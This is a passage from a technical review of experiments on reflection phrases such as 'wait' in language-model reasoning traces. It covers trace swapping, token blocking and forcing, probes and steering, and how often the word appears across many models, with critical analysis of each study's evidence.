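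The team warns that the phrase count is a surface measure and that they have not yet compared it with human labels. For example, the list includes "rather than", which a chemist may use without reconsidering anything. The counts also fail to predict how much negative feedback reduces accuracy. Under that feedback, the student used fewer of the phrases after the final stage than after the first, but lost far more accuracy.

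### Traces that belong to another problem

A trace can also be orderly but have nothing to do with the question. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example included a record of the search by A*, a standard algorithm that first explores the squares with the smallest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. In the swapped version of the training data, every maze kept its correct path but received the search record of a different maze.

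*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors in common with the maze paper, repeated the swap with artificial school mathematics problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and a program could check whether each step used the right quantities. The table gives the share of correct answers in both studies.

| Student | Test | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
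|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, mazes without loops | Same kind of maze | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model, mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Small model, mazes with random walls | Same kind of maze | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes without loops | Same kind of maze | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes without loops | Mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
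| Small model, school mathematics | Up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Small model, school mathematics | 20 operations | 18.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% |

The first three rows seriously challenge the idea that a trace must concern the problem it accompanies. Students trained on swapped traces never produced a valid search of the maze they were given, yet they found paths at least as well as students trained on correct traces. For mazes with random walls, the result held with a second starting seed and a second random swap. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy was lower than with either set alone. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning.

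The swapped students may do better partly because their traces break the required format less often. Across all five kinds of test maze, 31% of the traces from the student trained on correct searches of random-wall mazes broke the format, compared with 4% from its swapped counterpart. A student that garbles a long search or never finishes it may not produce a usable path.

The other rows support a different conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the rest, but training that model on swapped traces worked less well than training it without traces on four of the five kinds of maze, and training on correct traces worked best on four. In school mathematics, swapped traces were also worse than none, and only correct traces helped much on problems longer than those in training.

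A swapped trace in the maze experiment is still a complete A* search in the right order, so even this result does not show that traces can work without coherent structure. Li and colleagues' shuffled mathematical traces lost that order, so the two edits test different things. The maze result conflicts more directly with Cai and colleagues' Countdown experiment, in which training on solutions to the wrong puzzles prepared models poorly for reinforcement learning.

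Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the words in the opening sentences of each trace. Scrambling a tenth of the sentences did no harm. With 30% scrambled, students still solved 43.5% of the 20-operation problems, far more than without a trace, but with all of them scrambled they solved 1.8%. A partly unreadable trace can thus still be useful if enough of the calculation survives. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a related test on multiplication and dynamic programming, in which removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces had little effect. On such tasks, most of the benefit of a trace seems to come from its intermediate results.

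### From small tasks to open problems

One well-controlled puzzle can disprove a general claim, such as that a trace must concern the problem to help, but it cannot show how often exceptions occur elsewhere. Even on mazes, the result changed when the student model was Qwen3-8B, which hardly needed a trace to solve the ordinary ones.

Models trained from scratch are especially poor evidence about reflection phrases. They have never read ordinary text in which "wait" comes before a correction, so they have no pretrained habit for the word to trigger. The maze traces also contain no such phrases. Patel's student did have ordinary pretraining, but the competition allowed only 7,680 tokens per answer. Under the same limit, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 1 of 20 cryptarithms, and a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model ran out of tokens on every one. These results are weak evidence of what a large model could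 do with a higher token limit.

A maze contains everything needed to check a path, but a question about a chemical compound may depend on a measured value that the model does not know. The model can then follow every step of a check and still have nothing reliable to compare its answer with. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), models drafted an answer, wrote questions to test it, answered them separately and then revised the draft. Without outside tools, their error rate on formation energies was 29.5% with this procedure and 31.3% without it.

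Harder problems can also lead a model to reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, even when it was trained only on valid traces. Puduppully and colleagues trained a student model this way. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, but at 23 operations the share was 31.6%. More than half of those invalid traces had no arithmetic or formatting errors, and their only mistake was using quantities that the problem did not call for. The researchers warn against applying these figures to the largest models. But open problems are often harder than anything in the training data, and a reader who sees correct arithmetic and a confident "let me check" could easily miss the same kind of mistake.

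## Blocking, forcing and probing reflection phrases in trained models

The experiments so far changed the student model's training data. Researchers can also intervene on a trained model by blocking it from writing "wait", forcing it to write "wait" when it would have finished, or altering its internal state. Deleting phrases from training data tests whether a model needs them to learn to reason, while blocking them after training tests whether a model that learned with them depends on them. The results can differ because a trained model may rely on phrases that it could have learned to reason without.

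Blocking reflection phrases shortened large models' answers and usually changed their math accuracy very little. Some smaller models lost much more accuracy, especially on hard problems. Forcing a model to write "Wait" produced small, inconsistent gains.

### How blocking works

At each position, a model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

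p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u).

To block a token, the software sets its score to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the model can never choose it. The remaining tokens share out the missing probability in proportion to their own. If B is the set of blocked tokens, each of the others now has probability

p′(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(B)).

Suppose a model has just written 17 × 24 = 398. For the next word, it gives "So" a probability of 0.50, "Wait" 0.30, "But" 0.15 and "17" 0.05, and it checks its work after every one of these except "So". Blocking "Wait" raises "So" to 0.71, "But" to 0.21 and "17" to 0.07. The probability of a check falls from 0.50 to 0.29, so the model still checks its work more than half as often as before.

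If blocking reflection phrases doesn't change accuracy, the model may have started its checks with other words, or it may have lost checks that it didn't need. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the lost checks or the awkward text a model produces when it cannot use common words. Blocking other words for comparison and counting the remaining checks helps distinguish these explanations.

### Large models without "wait"

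In June 2025, *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* introduced a blocking method called NoWait. The researchers ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and collected frequent words from its traces. Their printed list of 17 entries includes "wait", "alternatively", hesitations such as "hmm" and "oh", words for checking such as "verify" and "check", and ordinary words such as "but", "another", "now" and "any".

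For each model, they blocked every token that contained one of these words, except for unreasonable matches, such as "Ohio" for "oh", which they removed by hand. The rule also matches "know", which contains "now", and "many", which contains "any", so the severity of the block depends on how thoroughly they removed such matches.

The table gives accuracy before and after blocking, with the change in length in brackets.

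| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−29%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 82.5 → 86.0 (−18%) | 42.0 → 42.0 (−36%) | Not reported |

The scores are averages over five runs. A 2-point change on AIME is three answers out of 150, so the AIME scores hardly changed. The larger gains on AMC may come partly from the limit of 32,768 tokens, because a trace that reached it before finishing counted as wrong, and shorter traces reach it less often.

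The deletion experiments by Li and colleagues and by Du and colleagues used traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. That model kept its AIME 2024 score while writing 36% less, so the teacher did not need reflection phrases to reach its usual score on that test.

Results with images were less favourable. Two models that reason about images, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and QvQ-72B-Preview, lost 0.1 to 7.3 points of accuracy on each of the four image benchmarks, while their answers became 21% to 60% shorter.

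The result most relevant to training on demonstrations comes from the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which were trained by distillation, whereas the 32-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning. Blocking reflection phrases affected all of the models about equally on AMC, but the distilled models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The NoWait paper concludes that distilled models depend on these phrases because they learned to reason from traces built around them.

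If so, a student model can do without the phrases when its training data never contained them, as the deletion experiments suggest, but still rely on them once it has learned them. However, the distilled models are also smaller, and the researchers did not compare distilled and reinforcement-trained models of the same size. The list of blocked words also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that cannot write "check", "verify" or "another" has trouble describing a check as well as announcing one.

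### Two distilled models under a tight limit

In May 2026, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They tried to suppress 31 words, either by telling the models in the prompt to avoid them and use formal, objective language, or by setting the words' token scores to minus infinity. For a word made of several tokens, such as "Alternatively", they blocked only the last token, so a model that had begun the word had to finish it differently.

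They also blocked two sets of control words, one random and one about as frequent as the reflection words. The table gives pass@1 on BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro (academic questions), AIME 2024 and GSM8K.

| Model and test | Nothing blocked | Prompt asks to avoid the words | Words blocked | Random words blocked | Equally frequent words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
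| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

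Blocking the words raised five of the eight scores and lowered three, while the instruction raised three and lowered five. On AIME, the larger model solved about half a problem more with the words blocked, and the smaller one solved about a problem and a half fewer.

The AIME scores with the instruction are especially unreliable. The 1.5B model scored 6.7% on pass@1 and 23.3% on pass@2. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, it solves it within two attempts with probability 2p − p², so pass@2 should be at most double pass@1. The pass@1 score was probably low by chance.

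More seriously, Yu and colleagues cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the same 1.5B model averaged more than 7,000 tokens and scored 30.8% on AIME 2024, twice the 15.1% that Yu and colleagues measured. Under such a tight limit, anything that shortens a trace helps the model reach an answer before the cutoff. The 1.5B model's score of 7.7% on MMLU-Pro also suggests that many answers were unusable, since the questions usually have ten options and random guessing would score around 10%. The limit may explain why blocking helped a distilled 7B model on AIME in these tests but badly hurt distilled models in the NoWait experiments, which allowed eight times as many tokens.

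The list is also odd for a test of reflection. It includes "I", "we", "Let" and "Using", which a model needs to write phrases such as "Let x be the number" or "we get". It leaves out "but", "however", "check" and "verify". The experiment therefore tests a conversational style more than it tests reflection phrases.

In all eight cases, the models scored higher with the listed words blocked than with either set of control words blocked. On AIME, the smaller model fell to 10.1 without the listed words and to 10.0 without equally frequent ones, so its loss may have nothing to do with reflection. But these controls are harsh. The equally frequent words for AIME include "number", "total" and "from", which a mathematical solution can hardly avoid.

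Yu and colleagues put more weight on pass@16, where the improvements were often larger. The 1.5B model's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 64.5 to 81.3 with the instruction in its prompt. But many of those questions offer only a few options, and random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries (1 − 0.75¹⁶). A change that merely made the answers more varied, or got more of them finished, could raise the score. Guessing is no help on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers up to 999. The 7B model's score on AIME rose from 48.1 to 58.8 with the words blocked, or about three more problems out of 30.

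### Checks that continue without the words

To find out whether the models still reflected, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini label each answer by whether it checked its work along the way, after reaching a solution, both or neither. On GSM8K, almost none of the 7B model's reflective answers stopped being reflective when the tokens were blocked, but many did when the prompt told the model to avoid them. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction made "wait" more frequent. Evidently, a model can keep checking its work without these words, and telling it to avoid them can suppress checking without reliably suppressing the words.

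One response to a GSM8K problem about apples changes course without using any word on the list: "There must be a mistake in my understanding. Rereading the problem". It later changes its answer from 170 to 350 because the first answer left out the sister's apples. The sentence that rejects 170 begins with "But", which is also not on the list.

This is evidence against the strong trigger hypothesis that a model needs the phrase to check its work. It does not show that checking continued at the same rate, because a response that checks its work once gets the same label as one that checks five times. In an example from the NoWait paper, Qwen3-32B worked through essentially the same algebra five times on an AMC problem before the intervention. Afterwards it kept two checks, one to discard an invalid root and one to substitute the solution into both original equations. If most reflections only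 confirm an answer, as *First Try Matters* found, a model can lose many of them with little effect on accuracy.

Some models revise an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal states. It counted a case as backtracking if the model favoured one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another for at least three steps and ended on it. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The link with accuracy is a correlation, and the researchers did not test the effect of preventing reversals. But their definition of backtracking does not depend on words, so the result shows that something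 like backtracking can occur without a phrase to trigger it.

### Forcing a model to write "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did the reverse in *s1* (January 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from a Google reasoning model. When the trained model generated the token that ends its reasoning, software replaced that token with "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and answered three.

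With this method, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems solved to 17. The improvement leveled off by the software's sixth intervention, and too many interventions sent the model into repetitive loops.

The gain could come from the word or from the extra reasoning. To compare the two, Muennighoff and colleagues twice stopped the model from ending its reasoning and added either one of several words or nothing.

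| What the software did | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Blocked the end, added nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Added "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Added "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Added "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Extra reasoning without an added word did not help, and it lowered the number of correct answers on MATH500 by 14. Since all the versions continue from the same first attempt, a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding a word therefore seems to matter once a model has to continue. The choice of word matters much less, because the results for "Wait" and "Hmm" differ by one AIME problem.

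But adding "Wait" produced only five more correct answers out of 728 across the three tests than letting the model stop. Much of its advantage over adding no word comes from the accuracy lost when the model had to continue without one, perhaps because a model that has finished has no obvious way to continue. An ordinary word such as "So" might also prevent that loss, but the experiment didn't include one. The results also don't show how many tokens each version added, so a word may have helped partly by making the continuation longer.

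*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the models repeated their earlier answers, and on some they switched back and forth between answers. The paper attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such experiments to the other half of the method, which cuts the reasoning short. Accuracy falls when a model has too few tokens, so it appears to rise with length even if forcing the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped adds nothing.

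These results support only a weak version of the trigger hypothesis. "Wait" can prompt a trained model to recheck its answer, as in the "raspberry" example, but rechecking seldom improved the answer on these tests.

### Information at reflection words

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, looked inside reasoning models for a sign that words such as "wait" are special. At each token, they estimated the mutual information between the model's internal state and its representation of the correct answer, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. They called a token a peak if its value exceeded

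Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the tokens fall below. Between 0.5% and 5% of tokens were peaks, depending on the model. They often corresponded to "Hmm" and "Wait", but also to "So", "Let", "Okay" and "The".

This part of the study is correlational and covers only the beginning of each trace. The average number of tokens analysed was between 490 and 512 for every model, and exactly 512 for the largest, so the researchers probably stopped at 512. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and tend to check their answers near the end. Words such as "Okay" and "Let" may be prominent only because they are common near the start.

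Qian and colleagues also prove that a model's probability of error is at most

½ [H(y) − Σⱼ I(y; hⱼ | h₁, …, hⱼ₋₁)],

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct answer y, and each term in the sum is the information that the internal state hⱼ adds to the earlier ones. The peaks measure something else, the total information in one state. If two states carry the same information about the answer, both can be peaks, but the second adds nothing to the sum. The bound therefore doesn't show that peaks reduce errors.

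A second experiment tested causation by setting the probability of the peak words to zero. Accuracy on mathematics fell substantially as the researchers blocked more of these words, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. The decline was uneven, and accuracy sometimes recovered. When the model could not write "Wait", it sometimes wrote "But wait" instead.

This seems to contradict NoWait, but the two papers used different word lists. After removing punctuation and single characters other than "I", Qian and colleagues had 15 peak words. Ten of them, including "So", "Let", "If", "Then", "Since" and "Therefore", are not on the NoWait list. A mathematical solution needs such words even without reflection. The random tokens are also a weak control, because most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare and blocking them does little harm. Yu and colleagues, who matched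 their controls for frequency, found that blocking ordinary words did more harm than blocking the words on their list.

### Confidence before and after a change of course

A model's confidence in its answer should change before it writes "wait" if the word reflects existing doubt, and afterwards if the word triggers the doubt. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this timing in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes, which are small models that predict another model's final multiple-choice answer from its internal activity. They separately used Gemini-2.5-Flash to label each paragraph in which the model backtracked, reconsidered something or reached a sudden realization.

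On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish in 215 of 522 traces by DeepSeek-R1. Even in those traces, where the model seemed certain of its answer, 2.0% of paragraphs contained a change of course, compared with 4.5% in the others. The claim in the paper's abstract that such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong for a difference of about two to one.

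In one trace, the probe predicted the answer to a question about the term "New World Order" with over 90% confidence before any reasoning began, but the model still went through all four options three times. In another, the model was about to answer a programming question using Python 2 rules. It then identified the question as one about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same point.

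The order of events varied by benchmark and model. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten paragraphs after a jump in confidence as elsewhere, which fits the view that the phrase is a sign. This pattern disappeared on GPQA Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b, reconsiderations tended to come before the jumps. The results also depended heavily on the length of the window and how large a jump had to be to count. They are correlational, and a hard question could independently cause both doubt and reconsideration, so the experiment leaves both hypotheses open.

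Changing course may not improve a model's answer, either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change of course as an "aha moment" only if the model consistently failed the problem earlier in training, seldom changed course on it then, and now does better when it changes course. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, cites recent studies in which changing course does not necessarily improve performance.

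### A cause that comes before the word

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, intervened on the internal state itself. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and the version of it that DeepSeek-AI had trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. GPT-4o marked the places in 300 traces where the reasoning model backtracked. The researchers fed the same traces to the base model and recorded its internal state about 8 to 13 tokens before each of these places, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They then calculated

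v = (average state before backtracking) − (average state overall).

Adding the direction v to the reasoning model's state as it wrote made it produce "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding v to the base model's state had no such effect, although v came from the base model. A similar direction calculated from the reasoning model (cosine similarity 0.74) did not make the base model backtrack either. The base model thus already represents something that comes before backtracking, and training on traces teaches the model to act on it.

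Ward and colleagues tested whether v merely makes the word "wait" more probable. They compared v with the directions that the model uses to choose "wait" and "but" as its next token, and found no significant overlap. Directions from later layers did favour these words but were less effective at inducing backtracking. So part of the cause of backtracking comes before the model writes the word, as with the internal features that Troitskii and colleagues identified.

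The intervention is causal, but it has limits. The main results measure backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they cannot fully separate the phrases from the act of backtracking. The researchers did find the count acceptable when they compared it with labels from people and GPT-4o. Adding random noise also made "wait" somewhat more frequent. The direction is active through much of an ordinary trace and does not reliably predict where the model will backtrack, so other mechanisms must contribute. The researchers studied only one reasoning model.

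This may help explain why students need so few demonstrations. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the backtracking they learn has to begin with "wait".

### Checks that a model writes and then ignores

A written check can help only if the model uses its result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this by changing the numbers in a step by up to 3 and making the model answer immediately. They did so once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. If a is the model's original answer, the score of a step is

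½ ( |p(a | context, step) − p(a | context, altered step)| + |p(a | altered context, step) − p(a | altered context, altered step)| ).

After the trace "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408. Let me check: 17 × 4 is 68, so 408," a model might answer 408 with probability 0.97. If the check is altered to end in 410, the probability might fall only to 0.95, because the first sentence already gives the answer. If the first sentence is altered to end in 406, the probabilities might be 0.60 with the original check and 0.10 with the altered one. The check's score is the average of the two differences, 0.02 and 0.50, which is 0.26. It would be zero if the model ignored the check in both cases.

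Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, every sentence of a check was decorative. The model had already found the side of an octagon to be 4.14 inches when it wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the same number to more decimal places.

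The score is causal because it comes from an intervention, but it only measures a step's effect on the answer the model gives immediately afterward. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss later effects, since a step may not change that answer but still guide what the model would have written next. They also tested whole steps, so the score does not isolate the effect of "wait".

In a further experiment, the researchers selected cases in which altered numbers in the earlier steps led the model to a wrong answer even though a correct check followed them. They then shifted the model's internal state during the check towards its typical state during influential steps. In the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases, with no change to the text. The model may therefore not use a correct check, whatever phrase introduces it.

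Zhao and colleagues also applied the score to training data. They removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 traces and trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the rest. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but by these figures the reduction is one third. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The experiment removed steps of every kind, and the model could already reason, so the result does not show that a new student could learn from such traces. But it suggests a way to choose which steps to delete from a demonstration, based on which ones the teacher used instead of a list of words.

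## Where "wait" enters a model's training history

Unlike the students in the deletion experiments, a model trained by zero-RL has no demonstrations from which to learn to write "wait". If such a model starts writing the word as its answers improve, the word looks useful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero seemed to be an example. Researchers have since found that base models already reflect before any reinforcement learning, and that most models that lack the word at the start of zero-RL become much more accurate without starting to use it.

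### The "aha moment" and the replies to it

The January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* includes part of an answer that an intermediate version of R1-Zero gave to a problem about the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides and rearranges, then breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI inferred that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

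The growing length of the answers complicates this. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and the answers immediately became longer and more accurate. The jump in "wait" came at about the same time. The five- to sevenfold increase in the ten reflective words is based on raw counts, not adjusted for length, as *Inherited, Not Invented* points out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared answers to 500 MATH problems before and after R1-Zero's training and found that correct answers grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, or eightfold. If answers grew by a similar factor during training, the ten words as a group may not have become a larger share of the text, although "wait" almost certainly did.

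Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, and found that it already produced reflective answers. In a problem about Pascal's triangle it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." They counted an answer as reflective only if a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini both classified it that way. They left "wait" off the keyword list because it produced too many false positives, so their counts do not measure how often the base model wrote it. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the model's pretraining data included many reasoning traces, as well as web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's training may therefore have made an existing behavior more common.

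To test whether reflection helped, Liu and colleagues took problems on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others. Comparing answers to the same problem controls for difficulty, but a model may reflect more when an attempt is going badly, which would hide some of the benefit.

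The company Essential AI looked for reflection even earlier in training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested 40 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pretraining of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint problems from six datasets, each with a worked solution that contained a deliberate error, followed by "Wait,". In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, the model got at least one problem right despite the error. When the flawed solution was the model's own, it did so in 154.

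One correct answer is weak evidence of reflection, since the largest dataset has 9,070 problems. Essential AI also counts every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error. The rise in accuracy with more pretraining is better evidence. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute averaged 0.76.

Since the researchers had supplied the word themselves, they also tried leaving it out, and tried replacing it with "Wait, I made a mistake". On a set of grade-school problems, accuracy with "Wait," fell between the two and closely followed

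A(wait) = e × A(mistake) + (1 − e) × A(nothing),

where e is the share of answers that openly acknowledge an error after "Wait,", and A(nothing) counts only correct answers that don't acknowledge one. With invented values of 0.4 for e, 0.6 for A(mistake) and 0.3 for A(nothing), accuracy would be 0.42. The models could recover without the word, but it helped when it led them to state that something was wrong. This supports the weaker trigger hypothesis. However, every solution in the test contained an error, so a model that objected to everything would have had no correct work to spoil.

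Self-correction can also develop during reinforcement learning without the conversational style. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication of R1-style training by Xie and colleagues, in which the model learned complex self-correction but did not write anything like "Wait, wait".

### The word's rate in 120 models

In October 2026, Kou, Hou and colleagues published a much broader history of the word in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They collected answers to MATH500 problems from 120 models and counted "wait", in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens. They treat a model as lacking the word if its rate is below 0.05, or once in 20,000 tokens. The next table groups the models whose training history is known.

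| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that writes the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that writes the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 zero-RL runs raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points, or 41.4 by the scores in the paper's appendix. The exception is a General-Reasoner model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Its accuracy rose 7.8 points, from 71.2% to 79.0%. The same recipe left a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model just below the threshold, at 0.04 per 1,000 tokens.

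Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller Qwen3 base model had learned the word in pretraining but seldom used it. Reinforcement learning could make even a very rare word more common if it appeared in successful attempts. A run that samples 512 answers of 800 tokens at every step produces about 410,000 tokens, so a word this rare would turn up about once per step.

Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B is the exception among the models fine-tuned on traces. Per 1,000 tokens, it starts sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times, but writes "wait" only 0.2 times. That is still above the threshold of 0.05, so the model is an exception only under a stricter cutoff of 0.5 that the paper uses elsewhere. The contrast between zero-RL and trace-trained models is sharper when the same cutoff is used for both. At 0.05, 1 of 18 zero-RL models and all 14 trace-trained models write "wait",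 and at 0.5, 0 of 18 and 13 of 14 do.

Developers can choose the style of the traces deliberately. DeepSeek-AI did this for R1, the teacher in many distillation experiments. It had people rewrite R1-Zero's traces in a more natural, conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more traces the same way, and then trained R1 on the results. DeepSeek-AI attributes R1's vivid manner mainly to this rewriting, which it did largely because users like to read reasoning in the first person.

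### Accuracy without the word

Some of the 120 models come from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, which almost never writes "wait".

| Model | Training after the base | MATH500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4 | Below 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Zero-RL | 83.8 | 0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Zero-RL | 76.4 | Below 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5 | 3.25 |
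| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on undisclosed data, then reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens and still scored slightly higher than the two models that write it constantly. A model of this size can evidently do well on MATH500 without the word, which is consistent with the small losses after deleting reflection phrases from training data. The comparison is weaker evidence about harder problems. Scores near 90% leave little room for differences, and the 8,192-token limit may have cut off answers from some of the trace-trained models.

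The size of the gains also depends on the prompt format researchers use to test the base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scored 10.8% with that project's format, but 35.8% and 50.4% with two others. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored anywhere from 0% to 69% on MATH500 depending on the format, and their zero-RL run raised its score to 80%. Part of the median gain therefore comes from learning to answer in the required format. But even measured from its highest base score, Open-Reasoner-Zero gained 41 points without the word "wait".

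These gains came without "wait", but the models may still have been checking their work. In the runs Kou and colleagues trained themselves from Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait", and almost all the reflection phrases that still opened sentences were "however". Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models are more likely to write "double-check", "re-evaluate" and "check again". The models may also have done some checking without saying so, as Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model did. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a word and not the behaviour behind it.

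Most of their comparisons are also observational. The released models differ in training data, reward and length limits as well as in whether they learned from traces, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the traces. The zero-RL models in their counts have at most 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero has several hundred billion. R1-Zero's base model wrote at least some "waits", so R1-Zero does not contradict the finding that zero-RL rarely introduces the word.

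### From pretraining to reinforcement learning in OLMo-3

OLMo-3 is an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released copies from every stage of training, which made it possible to find the stage at which "wait" appeared.

| Stage | MATH500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7 | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2 | 4.94 |
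| After zero-RL | 84.9 | 12.68 |

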